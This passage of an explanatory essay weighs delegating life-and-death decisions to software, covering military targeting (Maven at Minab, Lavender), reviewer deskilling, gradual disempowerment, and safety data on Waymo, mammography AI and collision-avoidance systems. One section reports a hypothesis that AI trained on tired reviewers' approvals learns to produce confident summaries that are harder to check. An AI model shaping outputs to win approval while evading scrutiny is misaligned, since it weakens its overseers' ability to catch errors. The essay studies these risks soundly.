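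A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data the military puts into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Several former officials also say that people made the mistake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the site probably came from a list of fixed targets that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this view, more AI might have saved the school, because software can compare old and new images of every site on a list.

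Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that the command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. A shortage of skilled reviewers would also be a human failure, though it would have begun long before anyone looked at this target.

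These critics are probably right that people caused the error by misclassifying the site and failing to correct the record. But Albergotti's sources spoke in March, months before officials described the reliance on Maven, and the origin of the error doesn't explain why nobody caught it. If some staff delegated the check for stale records to Maven, and Palantir considered it the military's job, then perhaps nobody did it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract terms.

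Maven may also have contributed just by speeding up the planning. Without it, planners might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and spent longer on each, or they might have made the same mistake with a paper list. The published accounts don't show which would have happened. They also differ on the role of the chatbot inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets.

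Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, and nobody has reported otherwise. But even with formal authority to decide, a person who approves a target because it is labeled a naval base on every screen is in a poor position to catch the error.

Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features have already caught some anomalies. *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, 72news.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command has made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added open data sources to track where civilians are. It also reports that some defence officials and experts privately think another such strike is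 still quite likely.

These changes address the lack of independent information, because a public map can contradict a military database. But they also give staff a better reason to assume that Maven will catch stale records, as some reportedly did before it had these features. Whether the new arrangement is safer depends on how many errors the software and staff catch together, and a few caught anomalies don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

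### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Human review can fail even when reviewers know that the machine makes mistakes. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Keating's summary of the report, officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. The magazine's sources said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

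At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. If 10% were wrong, the list would include 100 people marked by mistake. Checking that each person was a man would remove any women among them, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male relative or neighbour. Giving the officers an hour per name would not have helped much if they had spent it only confirming that the person was a man.

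The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't contradict the account, because officers can have such a rule and not follow it. No outside body has measured Lavender's error rate or how often officers catch its errors.

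### How a human check can protect a faulty system

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control.

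The five conditions are a rough test of when blame is fair. An officer with 20 seconds and no independent information has little chance of catching an error, even though her approval is on the record. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said after the Minab strike that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. Elish's argument is no excuse for commanders who decide how much time their reviewers get. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, some commanders at Minab also had a direct chance to stop the strike. The argument applies better to a junior reviewer who saw only the outdated record.

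Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also found that because the policies give a false sense of protection, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them. Requiring ineffective oversight can therefore be worse than requiring none if an agency would otherwise have rejected the system.

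Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans keep the final say over what to attack illustrates Green's concern. The assurance is probably true and may reassure the public, but it leaves open whether those humans could have recognised the school.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be present. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

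### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among a machine's real outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Schlicker and colleagues did essentially this when they gave doctors false recommendations about heart sounds. A hospital or an army could test its own staff this way, at their usual pace, provided it removes every planted error before anyone acts on it.

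Suppose the army with 20 reviewers adds 50 false targets to a day's 1,000, which cuts the time per target from 14.4 minutes to 13.7. If reviewers reject 30 of the 50, their measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. Planting 500 false targets over several weeks would narrow the range to roughly 56% to 64% if the measured rate stayed the same. The army should also count how many genuine targets the reviewers reject, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every false target.

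The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Reviewers might easily spot a tank in the middle of a lake and still miss a school whose classification is ten years old. To imitate Minab, testers would have to plant an outdated classification in the database, so that every reviewer sees the same wrong entry, and see whether anyone checks another source. Testers can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of, so the tests will probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual, which makes the measurement less accurate but might save lives.

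An organisation also needs records of where it used the machine. After a US airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, a senior official said the strikes had used AI targeting. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, the military now says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If so, the military cannot compare how often its reviewers miss errors with and without the software.

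Measuring how many errors reviewers catch is useful only if a bad result leads to a change in practice. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, or to commission an independent audit, even after grave harm to civilians. An army could set limits before the fighting starts. Suppose tests show that its reviewers catch 60% of errors when they have an hour per target but only 20% when they have 15 minutes. If commanders consider 60% the minimum, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day can approve at most 240 targets, even if the software proposes 1,000.

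## Why delegated authority is hard to take back

If an army finds that its reviewers miss most of the software's errors, it could give the decisions back to people, provided those people can still make them. In the formula for total harm, q, the error rate of people deciding alone, was a fixed number, but delegation can raise it because staff get less practice and managers stop paying for a workforce that could take over. Competitors who still delegate also put anyone who stops at a disadvantage.

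A small rise in q can change the decision. In the invented health service, people deciding alone caused 15 deaths a year and the poorly checked machine caused 18, so going back to people would save three lives a year. Suppose that after some years of delegation the staff's error rate has risen from 1.5% to 2%. Going back would now mean 20 deaths a year, two more than leaving the machine in charge, even though the machine hasn't improved. If staff recovered their old skill after a year of practice, the service would lose two more patients in the first year and save three in every later year, but managers who looked only one year ahead would never switch back.

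### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that operators lose skills and awareness of the situation as automated systems become more capable. The machine handles the ordinary cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones, which they are now least prepared to handle.

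The loss of Air France flight 447 is a common illustration of how automation can erode pilots' skills. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill. Automation could explain that too, since an airline has little reason to train pilots for something the autopilot nearly always does. One crash can't show how far pilots' skills in general had declined.

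Medicine offers better measurements of skill loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who had started using this software found fewer adenomas when they worked without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

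Budzyń and colleagues reviewed records from four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors carried out these procedures without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

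The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

The patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. Doctors might have begun using the software on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted procedures. Detection could also have changed with the season or for other reasons unrelated to AI. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89), but researchers could adjust only for recorded differences.

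Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. A change of habit seems more plausible. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on, which hints at such a change.

A later trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory result.

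| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the trial took the software away than before it arrived. (The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep the improvement, and they found no clear sign of that either.)

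Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If so, a hospital could take authority back, but should expect its doctors to perform worst in the first weeks.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial loss, and an odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies.

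Other features of the Norwegian trial could have hidden a decline. Each doctor used the software in only 69 to 312 procedures, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which might have offset any loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see a similar difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which unassisted detection did not decline after doctors began using AI.

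In all three studies, doctors using AI still handled the instrument and looked at the bowel themselves. A dispatcher who only reads a log of where software has sent ambulances gets much less practice, so the Norwegian result should not reassure anyone about her.

### Supervising as a cause of lost skill

In the new paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.

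Delegated authority can become hard to take back when an agent asks its user to approve one step after another. Nearly all the steps are fine, so the user reads them less and less carefully. She also does less of the task herself and understands it less well each month. By the time the agent proposes something dangerous, she may no longer look closely or know enough to recognise the danger. Some of this already happens with experienced programmers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

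Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that she can skim, but may hesitate over a long, honest one. If developers count her approvals as successes, training will make the next version produce more confident summaries, which are even harder to check. This can happen without any developer intending it. The loop is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured from start to finish.

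Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on skills is suggestive at best. It includes programmers' own accounts of boredom and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. We can't infer from reduced connectivity during essay writing whether someone would miss an agent's mistake. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real and explains why supervising agents is difficult, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

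They sort their remedies into six groups, and want organisations to combine several of them:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where the decision needs human judgment |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
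| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take breaks and rotate between assisted and unassisted work |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit if the output goes through |

The first example did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and people may satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks her review time can leave the window open while she makes tea.

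Regular practice without AI is probably the most useful remedy for an organisation that might need to take back a decision it has delegated. Practice keeps q down and lets the organisation measure it. But a hospital that reserves one working day in 20 for practice goes without the software's help on those days, and managers under pressure to save money can easily cut the practice because its benefit appears only when the software fails.

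### What organisations stop paying for

Even if all the staff stayed in practice, there might be too few of them. Suppose the invented health service once had 100 people who each made 1,000 decisions a year. After the machine takes over, managers keep 20 as reviewers and stop hiring trainees. Nobody updates the written procedure for working without the software, and the people who remember it retire. Each saving looks sensible at the time, because idle staff cost money every month and the machine may never fail. The US Army made similar savings on its Patriot crews.

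Organisations may cut investment in human skills before machines can do the job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If students expect software to read X-rays by the time they qualify, fewer will train as radiologists, and a hospital that later wants radiologists may not find them.

Now suppose the service learns that its machine causes three more deaths a year than human staff would. The 20 remaining staff can make only 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions, and training 80 replacements takes a year. If the service switches the machine off during that year, 80,000 patients go without a timely decision. If one in 500 of them dies as a result, 160 people die. At three lives saved a year, it would take about 53 years to make up for those deaths.

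The managers could avoid this by training the replacements while the machine keeps running. Paying for both for a year would be expensive but possible. However, this training would not help if a fault forced them to switch the machine off immediately.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes this argument further. It argues that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck delegate more, which erodes people's abilities until they can no longer contest the machine's decisions and the loss becomes permanent. Every step is plausible, but the paper presents an argument rather than data. The last step is the least certain, because the health service could still hire and train people if it paid for them.

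### When rivals delegate

A firm may want to keep its staff but be unable to afford them. For example, two ambulance companies might compete for contracts. The table shows invented figures for one company's yearly profit, in millions.

| | The rival keeps its dispatchers | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its dispatchers | 5 | 1 |
| The company delegates | 8 | 3 |

The company earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate. Each then earns 3 instead of the 5 it would earn if neither delegated, because they lose the savings by cutting prices to compete. If only one goes back to human dispatchers, its profit falls to 1. Both could earn 5 again by going back together, but only if they trusted each other or a regulator bound them both.

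The same pressure would spread an improvement just as quickly. If the software saved lives, patients would be glad that no company could afford to do without it. But companies respond to costs and contracts, which may have little to do with how many patients die.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Competitive pressure could explain this rise, but so could the software's usefulness. Saeri and colleagues also examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as an AI risk. Companies may not see the risk, or may prefer not to tell investors about it.

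Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. Economies and governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate, so people have influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Workers can strike, and customers can shop elsewhere. As AI replaces human labour and thought, this influence weakens, even if nobody plans it and no AI system seizes power. People or states that refuse to hand over decisions fall behind those that hand them over. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, since people without economic power have less sway over the state that is supposed to protect them.

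*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, connects this to individual users. A team of people and AI might outcompete a team of people alone because it is faster or cheaper, even if its work reflects human values less well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post that its author calls very rough, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could invest through AI systems that tell them the truth, and would see problems in advance. The author thinks that if AI systems pursue what their users want, the likely result is that a few people become very powerful. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned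 AI.

This is a good objection to the claim about all of humanity, but a patient is still at risk if the hospital no longer employs anyone who can overrule the software. Formal ownership may also protect the owners less than the author expects. The British government still acts in the King's name, though he decides almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because British monarchs lost their authority partly by force, when Parliament's side beheaded one and drove another from the throne, as well as by gradual drift.

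The post also questions whether handing decisions over is bad, since a well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people. It also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But time helps only if people can still respond, and staff cuts and lost practice gradually weaken that ability. Although the health service in the example had years of warning, it had only 20 people left by the end.

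Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating disruptions, count only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that might slow delegation or reverse it. People have often resisted new technology, so he thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. But he also lists lock-in among the social processes that will shape AI's future, so his argument makes the outcome harder to predict without showing that resistance would succeed.

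In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using a Delphi study, in which experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

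The experts' average estimate for competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to deploy AI, was 16.6% if current practices continue, with an interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. It fell to 7% if governments and organisations took pragmatic precautions, which suggests the experts don't regard the race as unstoppable. With those precautions, they put all 24 risks above 5% and only five above 10%. Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among the five, so its estimate lies between 5% and 10%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their main concerns but only twentieth in expected severity.

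These figures measure what the experts believe. Some volunteered for the survey, and they gave estimates only for risks in their own fields, where their concern may be highest. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A "catastrophe" of lost agency also might not involve any deaths, so the 5% to 10% estimate is not the probability of mass killing.

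### Cases in which people took authority back

People have withdrawn authority from dangerous systems, sometimes quickly. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The table compares Cruise's robotaxis with three systems from earlier sections.

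| System | Who withdrew authority | What people relied on instead | Time since the first known accident of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1987 | US and Canadian regulators | Other radiotherapy machines | About 20 months |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | The US Air Force | Officers who had to approve each shot | 11 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Aviation regulators worldwide | Other aircraft | Four and a half months |
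| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | A California regulator | Human drivers and other robotaxis | Three weeks |

In each case, someone other than the system's operator had the power to stop it. Cruise needed a permit to put its cars on the road, so the regulator could suspend the permit. This power doesn't guarantee prompt action. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, when China and other countries had already done so.

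People also still had alternatives. San Francisco had plenty of human drivers, and airlines could fly older aircraft, though they had to cancel some flights. The US grounding lasted until November 2020. It was easier to sustain because it applied to every airline at once, so none could gain an advantage by continuing to fly the MAX. Cruise had no such protection, since its rival Waymo kept operating. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

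Finally, the harm was visible, and people could trace it to the system. Withdrawal took longest with the Therac-25, partly because investigators initially blamed the hardware. Many bad delegations would be even harder to notice. Chance alone would make the hypothetical health service's yearly death total vary by about four, so nobody would withdraw the system over three extra deaths a year. To detect the difference, the service would have to leave a random share of decisions with people for several years and compare the results, which would also keep those people in practice.

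## When delegation saves lives

Withholding life-and-death decisions from a machine puts people at greater risk when the machine's uncaught errors are rarer than the errors of people deciding alone. People get tired, distracted and drunk, and a ban on delegation keeps their errors in place. A hospital may never notice three extra deaths a year from a machine it should have withdrawn. It is just as unlikely to notice three deaths a year that a machine it rejected would have prevented, because those patients die of ordinary human error.

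Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills. His argument works only if the machines do better than people, and the evidence for that is much stronger for some systems than for others.

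### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of ordinary passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas. The comparison gives more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
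|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation using Waymo's crash counts, and they treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The number of extra crashes under a ban would have been somewhat different, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home instead.

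*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covered 11 types of crash over the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, at 96% compared with human drivers (interval 87% to 99%), and no type was significantly more common.

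The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent check as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that human drivers never mention, so the researchers read the companies' accounts and counted only crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the statistical uncertainty from its count of 64 crashes.

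IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both figures could be right, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, used data only through the end of 2024, and did not weight its human crash rate by district. But the gap shows how much the estimated benefit depends on the choice of comparison.

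In these comparisons, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes because people don't report them. If the records missed none, the 82% reduction would shrink to 74%.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but empty driving also adds miles. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile would be only a 64% reduction per mile of useful travel.

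Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. On the IIHS figures, a driver who crashes less than about a third as often as average would not crash less by switching to a Waymo. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to be less severe.

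Newer human-driven cars are a tougher comparison, since many can brake by themselves. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Even against the latest generation of cars, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. (The reinsurer Swiss Re did this work with Waymo.)

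Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This is evidence against the concern that robotaxis cause crashes that count as someone else's fault, for example by braking so abruptly that the car behind hits them.

These objections probably wouldn't remove Waymo's advantage entirely, though together they could shrink it a good deal. There is much less evidence on deaths. Companies reported no fatal crashes during the IIHS study, but if human drivers caused one every 100 million miles, they would average only 0.5 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove.

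The record also covers only Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested, and it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. If a city let both systems drive on the same terms, Waymo's would probably prevent injuries, while Autoware.Universe would probably cause many.

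### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening that used AI.

The only decision the AI made by itself was how many radiologists would read each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also advised the radiologists on what they were looking at. But a radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI could neither diagnose a woman nor send her home.

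Even this much authority could do harm, because a cancer that the AI scored below the top level had one reader instead of two. In the same study's older records, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% would have had only one reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51), while the reading workload fell by 44.2%. But some cancers grow so slowly that finding them doesn't help the woman, so a better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

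Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that result in January.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

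The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the fall nonsignificant.

The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it partly reflects the higher number of detections. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so every extra detection raises it, even if the cancer would never have caused harm. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The remaining extra cancers may have been ones that would have been found at a later screening or never, and chance could explain part of the gap. Most of the extra cancers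 were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. None of these results shows how many women died.

MASAI therefore strongly supports letting AI decide who needs a second reader, but it is only weak evidence for letting AI read alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI as the only reader. Its AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04), but radiologists were reading the same mammograms, so nobody depended on the AI.

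### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two were on crossing routes at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend.

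FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute. One controller in Zurich was managing all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't get through. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

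The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order and said the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

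Each crew had followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual put the controller first, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator used clearer American guidance. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Having one crew obey TCAS while the other obeyed the controller was especially dangerous, because TCAS sends one aircraft up and the other down and relies on both crews obeying it.

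In January 2001, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided after a controller contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. International rules at the time did not tell pilots which to follow (Albright, 2012). Since November 2003, International Civil Aviation Organization rules have given a TCAS instruction to climb or descend precedence over the controller's.

This rule requires behaviour that might look like automation bias elsewhere. According to the German report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the only procedure TCAS allows after such an instruction is to follow it. A crew that checked with the controller first could use up the time it needed to avoid a collision. TCAS also had better information than the controller, because it was getting data directly from the other aircraft while the controller was moving between screens. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre,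 but for less than a minute TCAS has formal authority over its direction.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The US Air Force lets software take control of a jet to stop it from hitting the ground. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system first warns the pilot of an imminent crash. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs steeply and then hands back control. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

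In one case, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another jet, knew the student could not wake in time. With less than four seconds left, the software pulled the F-16 out of its dive.

Designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that took control during ordinary low flying could itself cause a crash. In tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That record is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560.

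Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives a higher count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s. But Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one of the F-22 cases a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. These counts have no comparison group, and somebody has to judge whether each pilot would have recovered unaided, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious.

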